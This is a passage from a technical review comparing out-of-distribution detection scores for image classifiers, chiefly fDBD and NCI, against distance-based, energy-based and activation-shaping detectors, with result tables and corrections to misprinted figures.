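This explanation has two weaknesses. An ETF fixes the angles between the class means and makes their lengths equal, but it can be any size. It is also centred on μ, not on the origin, so the argument predicts that ID features lie further from μ. In the fDBD ablation on ImageNet, however, OOD images from iNaturalist and Textures tended to lie further from μ than ID images did. The L1 norm alone reached AUROCs of 90.86 and 88.16 on these two sets, with a ResNet-50 of the same accuracy. (The deviation is a Euclidean length, which may account for part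 of the difference.)

Park, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, offer a rival explanation, in which length is a form of confidence. Replace every weight in the last layer with its sign, +1 if it is positive and −1 otherwise. This gives a cruder classifier, hidden in the original one, with the logit b_c·h for class c, where b_c is the vector of signs. They prove that

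0 ≤ ‖h‖₁ − b_c·h ≤ ‖h‖_∞ · ‖sign(h) − b_c‖₁,

where ‖h‖_∞ is the largest absolute entry of h. The L1 norm is thus at least as large as every hidden logit. It equals the largest one if the predicted class has positive weights wherever h is active.

For features without negative entries, the gap between the L1 norm and the hidden logit is twice the total activation in the entries whose weights are not positive. For example, if h = (3, 1, 0) and the class weights are (0.8, 0.2, −0.5), the hidden logit is 3 + 1 = 4, which equals the L1 norm, so the gap is 0. If the second weight were −0.2, the hidden logit would be 3 − 1 = 2, and the gap would be 2.

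Park and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images with different kinds of labels. Feature length separated OOD images from the training images whenever the network had to tell classes apart, even if the labels were random, but not when all the images had the same label. When every image was its own class and the network also trained on altered copies of it, feature length separated OOD images from new ID images too. An ETF with one vector for each of 50,000 images would need 49,999 dimensions, whereas a standard ResNet-18 has 512 features. Feature length can therefore help distinguish OOD images even where the geometry in Liu and Qin's explanation is impossible.

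The confidence explanation fits these results better but is incomplete. Park and colleagues checked how closely the L1 norm matches the hidden logit on a small fully connected network, not a ResNet. Their argument also assumes that OOD inputs get lower confidence, which is not always true. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) points out that unrecognisable images and adversarial attacks can also activate a network's filters, so OOD features are not always short.

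### When the length term helps

The benefit varies widely between Liu and Qin's four main test networks. The table gives average AUROC over each network's OOD sets:

| Network | α | pScore alone | Full NCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 0.01 | 90.47 | 90.46 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 0.001 | 84.41 | 88.56 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 0.001 | 93.26 | 93.64 |
| ImageNet Swin v2 | 0.001 | 78.87 | 80.97 |

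(The five individual results for full NCI on the ResNet-50 average 88.78, slightly more than the 88.56 that Liu and Qin report.)

Liu and Qin attribute the pattern to how tightly ID features cluster. The clusters are tight on the CIFAR-10 network, so the angle alone is enough, but looser on the ImageNet ResNet-50, so feature length adds more. They also note that the L1 norm does not capture how close OOD features are to the origin on the CIFAR-10 network.

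A higher average can hide losses on individual OOD sets. On the ViT, the length term reduced FPR95 on SSB-hard from 50.94 to 46.73 but raised it on NINCO from 30.68 to 33.79. Both are near-OOD sets, so whether a set is near or far does not predict whether the length term will help.

Liu and Qin also tried two other norms on the ResNet-50, the L2 norm (Euclidean length) and the maximum norm (the largest absolute entry). The AUROCs were:

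| OOD set | L1 norm alone | pScore alone | pScore + maximum norm | pScore + L2 | pScore + L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 68.80 | 66.81 | 66.81 | 69.12 | 73.90 |
| NINCO | 68.28 | 80.20 | 80.20 | 81.44 | 83.46 |
| iNaturalist | 90.86 | 92.67 | 92.66 | 93.96 | 96.95 |
| Textures | 88.16 | 91.87 | 91.87 | 92.77 | 96.63 |
| OpenImage-O | 78.47 | 90.51 | 90.51 | 91.73 | 92.98 |

The combination with L1 beats both its parts on every set, so length and angle must make partly different errors. The gain is largest on SSB-hard, the only set where length alone does better than pScore.

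L1 probably works better because it measures only the average activation. For P non-negative entries with mean m and variance v, the L1 norm is Pm, while the square of the L2 norm is P(m² + v). A few very large entries therefore count for more in the L2 norm, and the maximum norm depends only on the largest entry. According to *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the detector ReAct clips large activations because OOD inputs often produce unusually large ones. An OOD feature with a low average and a few spikes would look short under L1 but less so under the other two norms.

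The comparison may slightly understate how well L2 performs. For each norm, Liu and Qin report the best result from the same four values of α, which are a factor of ten apart. With 2,048 features, the L1 norm can be up to 45 times the L2 norm, so the best α for L2 may fall between two of the values they tried.

The L1 norm also helps KNN, another score that doesn't use feature length. On the same ResNet-50, KNN's average AUROC rose from 82.43 to 86.37, again with the best of four values of α. Liu and Qin take this improvement as support for their neural collapse explanation, but the confidence explanation predicts it equally well.

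How a detector uses length also matters. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) introduced GradNorm, a score that multiplies the L1 norm by a factor computed from the softmax probabilities. In Liu and Qin's tests, GradNorm averaged 83.33 on the ImageNet ResNet-50 but only 56.66 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Its product has no α to reduce the influence of length on a network where length does not help. Zhang and Xiang avoid this problem by using a weighted sum of length and cosine.

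Feature length can even harm OOD detection in a density model. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) estimates how common each feature is among ID data and reports much better far-OOD detection when all features are rescaled to length 1. Without rescaling, a perfect picture of a cat can be mistaken for OOD because its feature is unusually long. NCI avoids this error because it penalises only short features.

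### How to choose α

Researchers tuned early post-hoc detectors using real OOD data. *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) reports that ODIN's developers used OOD examples, and that later work used adversarial examples instead to estimate performance more realistically.

Liu and Qin choose α from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 by treating noise images as OOD, with pixel values drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, they picked 0.001, which gives the same AUROCs on the real OOD sets as the best of the four values. The choice on CIFAR-10 is harder to follow. Liu and Qin write that validation automatically selects a low α when feature length is uninformative, yet they report 0.01 there, ten times the ImageNet value.

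They also varied α around 0.001 on the ResNet-50:

| α | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 88.27 |
| 0.0008 | 88.55 |
| 0.0010 | 88.59 |
| 0.0012 | 88.50 |
| 0.0014 | 88.23 |

An error of 40% in either direction worsens the result by less than 0.4 points, so there is little need for a fine search around a good value. A bad choice among the four candidates would be off by a factor of ten or more, which the test does not cover. At 0.0001, the length term has only a tenth of its weight, so most of the four-point gain over pScore would probably disappear.

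Noise images are not always a good substitute for real OOD data. Mondal and colleagues tuned five other detectors on Gaussian noise and on adversarially altered ID images. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with iNaturalist as the OOD set, KNN reached an AUROC of 63.79 after tuning on noise and 86.37 after tuning on adversarial images. ReAct did better with noise, reaching 96.07 compared with 92.40 for adversarial images. Both detectors have only one setting, so even a detector with little to tune can have a large error. Mondal and colleagues also had to choose the strength of the noise, which affected results considerably. They did not test NCI, whose four candidate values leave less room for error than the 500 values of k in their KNN search.

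Mondal and colleagues leave out some of the training classes, retrain the network, and tune the detector to recognise the missing classes as OOD. This needs no outside data, and the held-out classes resemble near-OOD inputs more closely than noise does. But it requires additional training, and the main convenience of a post-hoc score is that it avoids this. For ImageNet, they tried six numbers of left-out classes with five random selections each, which meant training 30 additional networks.

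Users of the pytorch-ood library may be running NCI without its length term. According to the documentation in *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.nci*, α "has to be determined manually", and its default is 0, which leaves only pScore. Comparisons that use the library therefore need to report α, because the versions with and without the length term differ by about four points on an ImageNet ResNet-50.

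### What remains without α

fDBD and pScore have no hyperparameter. Liu and Qin's results mark both as hyperparameter-free, but not full NCI. Even so, anyone who uses fDBD or pScore has to supply or decide three things.

**A threshold.** Every detector needs one.

Computing the training mean μ takes one pass over the training features, which can be a problem for a downloaded network whose training images are unavailable, but a random sample of them is usually enough. With n independent training images, the typical error in μ is the typical deviation of a feature divided by √n, so 10,000 images give an error of about 1% of that deviation.

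Both scores use the penultimate layer because the boundaries are flat there and the class weight vectors apply there. The choice of layer is more open for feature length. Yu, Shin and colleagues (2023), in the published version of the block selection paper, found that the norm from an earlier block of layers can be a better indicator than the norm from the last block. Their method picks the block using artificial OOD images made from ID images.

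Extensions can bring settings back. Activation shaping needs a percentile, and the version of fDBD for language models needs a number k of tokens.

### The value and limits of a fixed formula

Tuning on one kind of OOD data can make a detector worse at recognising another, and nobody knows in advance which kind it will encounter. Mondal and colleagues found that switching between OpenOOD's tuning sets changed some detectors' FPR95 enough to alter their ranking. A fixed formula avoids this problem.

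Standard benchmarks may understate the advantage of fDBD and pScore over tuned detectors. OpenOOD tunes detectors on images from Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR classifiers and from OpenImage-O for ImageNet classifiers, and it also draws test images from both collections. Tuned baselines therefore benefit from using images from one of the test collections, while fDBD and pScore do not. In practice, images so similar to the inputs a detector will face would rarely be available for tuning.

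However, a formula with nothing left to tune can still contain choices that its designers made with the benchmarks in view. fDBD belongs to a larger family of scores,

(average of the k smallest boundary distances) / (deviation)^γ,

with k = C − 1 and γ = 1. Liu and Qin tested smaller values of k and, in effect, γ = 0 on the same CIFAR-10 or ImageNet benchmarks that supply their main results. They did the same for pScore when they compared it with the plain cosine and the Euclidean distance on the ImageNet OOD sets. They give geometric reasons for each choice and state that they did not tune k, so there is no sign that they searched for the best-scoring formula. But the ablations cannot show that the same choices would be best elsewhere, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that the most competitive score depends on the geometry of the network's features. Tests on networks and OOD sets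 that played no part in the design are stronger evidence for a fixed formula.

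## How the scores compare with distance-based and energy-based detectors

Most published comparisons of fDBD and NCI come from Liu and Qin themselves. For fDBD, Liu and Qin used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with four OOD sets each. Each cell gives the average AUROC, then the average FPR95:

| Score | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.14 / 60.78 | 81.94 / 66.95 |
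| ODIN | 91.94 / 42.72 | 85.41 / 56.48 |
| Energy | 91.83 / 44.88 | 86.17 / 58.41 |
| Mahalanobis | 86.99 / 36.35 | 55.47 / 87.43 |
| KNN | 94.15 / 33.66 | 85.01 / 53.97 |
| ViM | 94.05 / 32.24 | 85.93 / 62.91 |
| fDBD | 94.20 / 31.09 | 89.26 / 51.19 |

(Two of the ImageNet AUROCs, for softmax probability and Mahalanobis, differ slightly from the printed averages because they are recomputed from the individual results.)

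fDBD has the best averages on both benchmarks, but its lead over KNN on CIFAR-10 is only 0.05 points of AUROC. Each of the two scores wins on two of the four OOD sets, and Liu and Qin give no measure of how much the results vary between training runs, so this is effectively a tie. The lead over Energy on CIFAR-10 is more substantial, at 2.4 points. On ImageNet, fDBD leads Energy by 3.1 points and KNN by 4.3.

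The ImageNet average hides a large exception. These are the AUROCs on the individual sets:

| OOD set | Energy | KNN | ViM | fDBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.95 | 86.47 | 87.42 | 93.67 |
| SUN | 85.89 | 80.72 | 81.07 | 86.97 |
| Places | 82.86 | 75.76 | 78.40 | 84.27 |
| Textures | 85.99 | 97.07 | 96.83 | 92.12 |

On Textures, KNN accepts 11.77% of the OOD images at the usual threshold, while fDBD accepts 37.50%. ViM does almost as well as KNN. KNN and ViM both react strongly to features that point in directions rare in the training set, which close-up photographs of surfaces may well produce. A component in such a direction affects fDBD only by increasing the feature's deviation from μ.

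Liu and Qin attribute fDBD's advantage over KNN on ImageNet to the class-specific information in the decision boundaries. The results are consistent with this explanation, since Energy also uses the class weights and has a higher average AUROC than KNN. But fDBD and KNN differ in several other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference causes the advantage.

### Contrastive training and other architectures

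KNN should do particularly well on networks whose features form tight clusters. Supervised contrastive training encourages this by giving images of the same class similar features and images of different classes dissimilar ones, before a linear classifier learns to separate the classes. Liu and Qin compared the scores on two such networks, and on a DenseNet and a vision transformer (ViT) with ordinary training:

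| Network | KNN | fDBD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, contrastive | 97.86 / 12.18 | 97.60 / 11.85 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet | 96.55 / 18.25 | 96.19 / 18.52 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, contrastive | 90.91 / 38.47 | 92.84 / 32.79 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | 91.76 / not given | 92.89 / not given |

(The printed FPR95 for fDBD on the contrastive ResNet-50 is 37.79, but the four individual results average 32.79.)

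fDBD and KNN differ by at most 0.4 points of AUROC on every CIFAR-10 network in the paper, but fDBD scores higher on every ImageNet network. Contrastive training reduces fDBD's ImageNet lead from 4.3 points to 1.9 because KNN benefits more from it.

On the ViT, fDBD's strongest competitor is ViM, but a misprint makes it unclear which scores higher. ViM's printed average is 92.77, just below fDBD's 92.89, but its four individual results average 93.12. The error is probably ViM's AUROC of 92.13 on Textures, which is the same as its result on SUN. Liu and Qin's NCI paper tests what appears to be the same ViT and gives ViM 90.80 on Textures, which would bring the average close to the printed 92.77. fDBD therefore probably leads, but by only about 0.1 points.

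Changing how a network is trained can improve OOD detection more than changing the detector, though it requires retraining the network. Contrastive training raised fDBD's AUROC by 3.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.6 on ImageNet, more than its original lead over Energy on either benchmark. In Liu and Qin's CIFAR-10 tests, training with T2FNorm, which normalises features, also raised NCI's average AUROC from 88.79 to 92.72 on near-OOD sets and from 91.30 to 97.56 on far-OOD sets.

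### Latency

Both papers also present speed as a reason to prefer the new scores. These are the times per image in milliseconds, including the time the network itself takes:

| Score | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.53 | 6.85 |
| fDBD | 0.53 | 6.81 |
| NCI | 0.54 | 6.84 |
| ViM | 0.70 | 9.55 |
| KNN | 1.95 | 10.31 |
| Mahalanobis | 2.83 | 35.83 |

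fDBD and NCI add no measurable delay. KNN makes the CIFAR-10 classifier almost four times as slow. Its relative cost is smaller on ImageNet, where the network takes longer to run. The ImageNet times for KNN and Mahalanobis come from Sun and colleagues, who measured 7.04 milliseconds for softmax probability, so KNN added about 46% in their test.

However, KNN does not have to search the whole training set. Sun and colleagues tried a version that stores only 1% of the ImageNet training images. In the figures that Liu and Qin reproduce, this version took 7.04 milliseconds, the same as softmax probability, and its average AUROC fell only from 85.01 to 84.59. On ImageNet, fDBD's better detection is therefore a stronger reason to use it than its speed.

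ViM's measured delay may also come partly from the implementation. ViM added roughly 40% to the running time, but with a subspace of 1,000 dimensions, computing the residual takes only about two million multiplications, compared with several billion operations in a ResNet-50. A more efficient implementation might remove much of the delay.

### NCI has the best average, not the best result everywhere

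Liu and Qin designed NCI to work reasonably well on many networks. They point out that detectors that are strong on CIFAR-10 are often weak on ImageNet, and the reverse, so a user with a new network does not know which one to choose. Their tests use the OpenOOD sets, which include near-OOD images. The table gives average AUROC:

| Network | Energy | KNN | ViM | Scale | fDBD | NCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
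| CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | 90.00 | 92.18 | 91.88 | 86.01 | 89.36 | 90.46 |
| CIFAR-10 DenseNet | 92.00 | 93.63 | 92.17 | 93.62 | 94.27 | 94.49 |
| CIFAR-100 DenseNet | 76.92 | 80.63 | 77.60 | 80.08 | 82.63 | 83.26 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 84.04 | 82.55 | 84.44 | 90.28 | 86.05 | 88.56 |
| ImageNet ViT-B/16 | – | 91.44 | 93.31 | 94.09 | – | 93.64 |
| ImageNet Swin v2 | – | 75.88 | 75.76 | 76.71 | – | 80.97 |

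Scale is a modified version of Energy, explained below. NCI has the best result on three of the six networks (the two DenseNets and Swin v2). KNN is best on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, and Scale is best on the ImageNet ResNet-50 and the ViT. NCI averages 88.6 over all six networks, compared with 86.8 for Scale, 86.1 for KNN and 85.9 for ViM. Without Swin v2, NCI still leads Scale by 1.3 points.

NCI's advantage over the best older detectors is a little smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Liu and Qin average the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and compare NCI's 89.51 with softmax probability and five older detectors. The closest is ViM, at 88.16. They leave out ReAct, which averages 88.2, and GEN, a score based on softmax probabilities, which averages 88.3. NCI still leads, but only with its length term. Without that term, pScore averages 87.4, about the same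 as KNN.

fDBD also does better in these tests than its position on the first network suggests. Over the four networks on which Liu and Qin tested it, its AUROC averages 88.1, behind NCI's 89.2 but ahead of Scale's 87.5 and KNN's 87.2. It beats Energy on three of the four.

Every detector did poorly on Swin v2. NCI led by more than four points, but its average FPR95 was still 65.83, compared with 75.70 for KNN. Swin v2 is the most accurate of the ImageNet classifiers (82.94%, against 76.65% for the ResNet-50), so a more accurate classifier can make OOD detection harder.

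KNN was again strong on Textures. On Swin v2 it scored 85.19, compared with 81.43 for NCI, although NCI was better on the other four sets. On the ResNet-50 the difference was small, with 97.09 for KNN and 96.63 for NCI.

Some of the printed figures need correcting:

- On the ViT, the AUROCs for Textures repeat those for OpenImage-O for every detector except ViM. The averages appear to use the correct values. KNN's average, for example, implies 90.82 on Textures, exactly the figure in the fDBD paper.
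- On Swin v2, KNN's AUROC on OpenImage-O repeats its FPR95 of 67.14. Its average implies an AUROC of about 83.6.
- Mahalanobis has a printed average FPR95 of 38.11 on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, which would put it close to NCI's 36.27. The individual results average 71.73.
- With its corrected average of 88.78 on the ImageNet ResNet-50, NCI moves from third place to second, just ahead of ASH, another modified version of Energy, at 88.71.

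### Why fDBD's CIFAR-10 results disagree

fDBD averages 94.20 on CIFAR-10 in one paper and 89.36 in the other, although both use a ResNet-18. In the second paper it is even slightly worse than softmax probability, which averages 89.83.

The papers share three OOD sets, SVHN, Places365 and Textures, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the network from the effect of the OOD sets. These are the average AUROCs on the shared sets:

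| Score | ResNet-18 in the fDBD paper | ResNet-18 in the NCI paper |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.47 | 90.09 |
| Energy | 90.57 | 90.17 |
| KNN | 93.69 | 92.53 |
| ViM | 93.70 | 93.05 |
| fDBD | 93.65 | 89.69 |

fDBD loses 4.0 points on the same three collections, so most of its 4.8-point fall has nothing to do with the choice of OOD sets. The remaining 0.9 points come from dropping iSUN, on which fDBD did well, and adding CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and MNIST. The largest change is on SVHN, where fDBD falls from 96.07 to 87.45.

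The main difference is the trained network. For the fDBD paper, Liu and Qin trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs and reached 94.21% test accuracy. For the NCI comparison, they used a pretrained network from OpenOOD with 95.06% accuracy. Small differences in how the two papers prepared the shared OOD sets could also contribute, but the DenseNet results suggest they matter little. Both papers describe the same DenseNet training recipe, and fDBD's average on the shared sets is 95.34 in one and 95.36 in the other.

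The other scores change much less between the two ResNet-18s. This comparison is not perfectly controlled, because Liu and Qin copied the softmax probability, Energy, KNN and ViM results from OpenOOD but ran fDBD themselves.

fDBD is not the only detector with this problem. *DAVIS* reports an AUROC of 98.13 for Scale on SVHN with another CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, whereas Scale reached only 86.06 on the OpenOOD network. On Textures the figures are 95.61 and 83.48. A detector's ranking on one CIFAR-10 network is therefore weak evidence about its ranking on another, even if the architecture is the same and the accuracy is similar.

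fDBD's average AUROC also depends on the quality of the ID images. It fell from 94.20 to 91.91 when Liu and Qin replaced the CIFAR-10 test images with versions that had mild noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortion, and to 90.86 when these changes were one level stronger. Liu and Qin did not run KNN or Energy in this test, so it is unclear whether fDBD is more or less sensitive to image quality than those detectors.

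### Activation shaping

The strongest competitors on ImageNet change the feature before computing a score from it. This is called activation shaping, and its three best-known forms are ReAct, ASH and Scale. Take the feature (6, 3, 1, 0) as an example:

- **ReAct** lowers every entry above a threshold to that threshold. With a threshold of 4, the feature becomes (4, 3, 1, 0). The threshold is a percentile of the activations on ID images.
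- **ASH** keeps the largest entries, scales them up and sets the rest to zero. If it keeps two entries, the result is a multiple of (6, 3, 0, 0).
- **Scale** multiplies the whole feature by one factor, which depends on how much of the feature's total lies in its largest entries. The result is a multiple of (6, 3, 1, 0).

All three originally used Energy as the score, but Liu and Qin also combined them with fDBD on the ImageNet ResNet-50. They shaped both the test features and the training mean μ. Each cell gives average AUROC, then FPR95:

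| Shaping | Energy | fDBD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.17 / 58.41 | 89.26 / 51.19 |
| ReAct | 92.95 / 31.43 | 93.76 / 30.39 |
| ASH | 95.12 / 22.80 | 94.87 / 24.44 |
| Scale | 95.70 / 20.02 | 95.61 / 20.85 |

Shaping improves both scores far more than switching from Energy to fDBD does. It also reduces fDBD's lead over Energy from 3.1 points to 0.8 with ReAct, and fDBD falls slightly behind with ASH and Scale. On a ResNet-50 where shaping is available, these results give no reason to replace Energy with fDBD.

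Scale improves fDBD by 6.35 points. If all the biases were zero and the shaped mean lay at the origin, fDBD would ignore the length of a feature, so the whole gain must come from the biases and the position of the mean. In a ResNet, the mean lies well away from the origin, so stretching a feature changes its direction from the mean.

Liu and Qin use the shaping percentiles from the original papers, the 80th for ReAct and the 90th for ASH and Scale. They argue that combining fDBD with shaping needs no intricate tuning because fDBD has no hyperparameters, but fDBD with Scale does have one, the percentile.

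Scale and ASH do not improve Energy on every network. On the OpenOOD CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, they had AUROCs of 86.01 and 77.41, both worse than the 90.00 of unmodified Energy. On Swin v2, ASH had an AUROC of 56.57, close to chance. *DAVIS* reports that on Swin-B, a related transformer, Energy had an average AUROC of 62.45 over five far-OOD sets, while Scale (28.54) and ASH (16.52) did much worse than chance.

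*DAVIS* attributes these failures to design choices in newer networks, such as different normalisation and activation functions other than ReLU. The lack of ReLU may be especially harmful to Scale, because a feature can then have negative entries, which can cancel the positive ones in its total. The share of the total that lies in the largest entries then no longer has a clear meaning. Liu and Qin tested fDBD with shaping only on the ResNet-50, so it is not known whether the combination fails in the same way.

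### DAVIS and Catalyst

Two papers from 2026 by the same team report much larger improvements over fDBD and NCI. Both start from the observation that a convolutional network discards information just before the last layer. For each entry of h, the network computes a small grid with one activation per image region, then averages the grid. The grids (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both average to 1, but their standard deviations are 0 and 1.73, and their maximums are 1 and 4.

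*DAVIS* puts some of this information back into the feature. One version adds a multiple of each grid's standard deviation to its average, and the other replaces the average with the maximum. The new feature then goes into an existing detector. Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, leave the feature alone and multiply the detector's score by

γ = Σ min(f_i, c),

where f_i is the average, standard deviation or maximum of grid i, and c is a clipping threshold. In a ResNet, the sum of the grid averages is the L1 norm of h. The version of Catalyst that uses averages therefore multiplies the score by a clipped L1 norm, whereas NCI adds the L1 norm to pScore.

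Hassan and colleagues also tried adding γ to the score. This worked about as well, but for a ResNet-50 it required a clipping threshold at or below the 1st percentile of the activations, which made the result sensitive to the exact setting. NCI instead controls the size of its length term with the weight α, so it does not need such an extreme threshold.

In their headline results, *DAVIS* and Catalyst have a much lower FPR95 than fDBD. *DAVIS* reports 13.72 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, compared with 31.09 for fDBD, and 20.17 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 51.19. Catalyst reaches 17.64 on ImageNet, which Hassan and colleagues describe as a 65.54% reduction from fDBD.

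These comparisons set combined methods against plain fDBD. The *DAVIS* result on ImageNet also uses Scale, and the Catalyst result also uses ReAct, while the figures for fDBD are those that Liu and Qin reported without any shaping. A fairer comparison includes the shaped versions, all with the same four OOD collections:

| Detector on an ImageNet ResNet-50 | Tested by | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| fDBD | Liu and Qin | 51.19 |
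| fDBD + ReAct | Liu and Qin | 30.39 |
| fDBD + Scale | Liu and Qin | 20.85 |
| Energy + Scale | Liu and Qin | 20.02 |
| Energy + Scale | *DAVIS* | 21.89 |
| Energy + Scale + DAVIS | *DAVIS* | 20.17 |
| Energy + ReAct + Catalyst | Hassan and colleagues | 17.64 |

The 31-point advantage of *DAVIS* over fDBD shrinks to 0.7 points once fDBD also uses Scale. In the *DAVIS* experiments, the new features lowered FPR95 by only 1.7 points compared with Scale alone. Catalyst's advantage over fDBD remains larger, at 12.8 points when fDBD uses ReAct and 3.2 points when it uses Scale.

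On CIFAR-10, the new features make a much greater difference. *DAVIS* gets its result of 13.72 by combining the grid maximums with DICE, which computes Energy from only the most important weights of the last layer. DICE alone averages 36.7 on the same network and four OOD sets, so most of the improvement comes from the maximums.

The comparisons with NCI have a similar weakness. *DAVIS* reports relative reductions in FPR95 of 33.87% on CIFAR-10 and 22.58% on ImageNet compared with NCI. On ImageNet this would lower NCI's 39.25 to about 30.4, but Scale alone reaches 34.96 in Liu and Qin's tests. For CIFAR-10, Hassan and colleagues report a 33.43% reduction with Catalyst and ReAct, again using the published result for NCI. That result comes from the OpenOOD ResNet-18, on which several detectors did unusually badly. If Hassan and colleagues ran Catalyst on a different ResNet-18, the difference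 in networks could account for part of the gap.

Both methods also require tuning. *DAVIS* sets the weight of the standard deviation by adding noise to ID images and treating the results as OOD, which gives weights of 3.0 for CIFAR networks, 0.5 for ImageNet ResNets and 2.0 for Swin-B. Catalyst sets its clipping percentile in a similar way. Both are therefore more comparable to full NCI, which also needs noise images to set α, than to fDBD or pScore.

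Catalyst helps less with near-OOD images. Hassan and colleagues found only marginal gains over Scale in telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, and suggest this is because the features of the two datasets are too similar.

In the *DAVIS* results, whether distance or energy works better also depends heavily on the architecture. Averaged over five far-OOD sets, Energy had an AUROC of 86.99 on the ResNet-50, compared with 81.78 for KNN. On Swin-B, KNN scored higher, with 86.96 compared with 62.45 for Energy. Adding the standard deviations to the features raised KNN's AUROC on Swin-B to 91.59 and lowered its FPR95 from 69.14 to 37.17, the best result in that comparison.

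## What independent tests show about when the scores work

Most comparisons so far come from Liu and Qin or from teams promoting a newer detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, who had no score of their own to promote, compared 22 detectors, including fDBD and NCI, on a much wider range of networks. They used 280 convolutional networks (VGG-13) trained from scratch and 40 ViTs fine-tuned after pretraining on ImageNet. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broad ones, and Tiny ImageNet.

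The benchmark divides the OOD datasets into near, mid and far shifts by CLIP distance. For the CIFAR classifiers, the near sets are the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet. The mid sets are house numbers and the scene collections iSUN and LSUN, and the far sets are Places365 and Textures. KNN is not among the 22 scores, so the benchmark doesn't show whether fDBD beats it.

### How the benchmark ranks scores

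Instead of AUROC, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier use two measures based on errors among accepted images. An accepted OOD image counts as an error, and they leave out ID images that the network misclassifies. Suppose a test contains three correctly classified ID images and one OOD image, which has the second-lowest score. A detector that accepts images one at a time, from the highest score down, makes these errors:

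| Images accepted | Errors as a share of accepted images | Errors as a share of all four images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is essentially the average of the middle column, and AUGRC, its generalised version, is the average of the right-hand column. Here the averages are 15% and 12.5%. If the OOD image had the highest score instead, they would be 52% and 25%, so errors at the top of the ranking raise AURC much more than AUGRC. AUGRC rises by the same amount for each place an OOD image moves up the ranking, so on a fixed set of images it ranks detectors exactly as AUROC does.

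Leaving misclassified ID images out of a test raises the AUROC of scores that measure confidence. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) measured this effect on ResNet-50 networks in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. Softmax confidence separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUROC of 90.72, but from misclassified ones with an AUROC of 67.70. KNN's AUROC fell less, from 89.13 to 83.96.

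Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report groups of tied top scores instead of a single best score. They rank the scores on each combination of network and OOD dataset, then test whether each pair's average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. The leading group contains the score with the best average rank and others that do not differ significantly from it or from one another. The tests do not correct for the large number of pairs. With a correction, the groups grew but kept all their original members. The evidence that a score belongs in a leading group is therefore solid, and much stronger than the evidence that scores outside the group are worse.

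### The leaders change with the shift and the network

The table lists the scores that appeared most consistently in the leading groups:

| Task | VGG-13, trained from scratch | ViT, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Finding misclassified ID images | softmax confidence, GEN | softmax confidence, GEN |
| Near shift | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | no consistent leader |
| Mid shift | CTM, fDBD, Energy | kernel PCA error |
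| Far shift | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | pNML, residual, ViM |

NNGuide multiplies Energy by a measure of similarity to the nearest training features. The residual score is ViM without the logits, and kernel PCA error is a similar but non-linear score. pNML estimates how much refitting the last layer to a new image could change the prediction for that image.

On VGG-13, fDBD becomes competitive as the shift grows, but the pattern varies with the ID dataset. With CIFAR-100, fDBD shared the lead with CTM and NNGuide on mid shifts and led alone on far shifts. With CIFAR-10, Energy led alone on mid shifts, and NECO was among the leaders on far shifts.

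In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's tests on VGG-13, NCI did less well than fDBD. CTM and Energy were among the most frequent leaders under all three training methods, and fDBD was under two. NCI was in the next tier, with NECO and NNGuide. The choice of its weight α may have held it back. Liu and Qin chose α by how well NCI rejected noise, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier chose it by how well NCI found misclassified ID images, and the value that does that best is not necessarily the best for finding unseen classes.

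Another weakness of the comparison affects every score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier chose separately for each score whether to use networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. For CIFAR-10 with ordinary training, they ran Energy on networks trained with dropout and fDBD on networks trained without it. Some of the differences between scores may therefore come from the networks.

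On the fine-tuned ViTs, neither fDBD nor NCI was among the main leading scores at any degree of shift. When the shifts for CIFAR-100 are divided only into near and far, fDBD is one of eight scores tied for the lead on far-OOD data. When mid shifts are treated as a separate group, kernel PCA error leads on the mid shifts, and the residual and ViM lead on the far ones.

### Does neural collapse explain the pattern?

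Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect the change in the top-performing scores to neural collapse. The two kinds of network differ most clearly in self-duality, which is strong on VGG-13 and weak on the ViTs. On the ViTs, the class means lined up poorly with the weight vectors, even though the weight vectors were about as equal in length as on VGG-13 and the angles between them were slightly more even.

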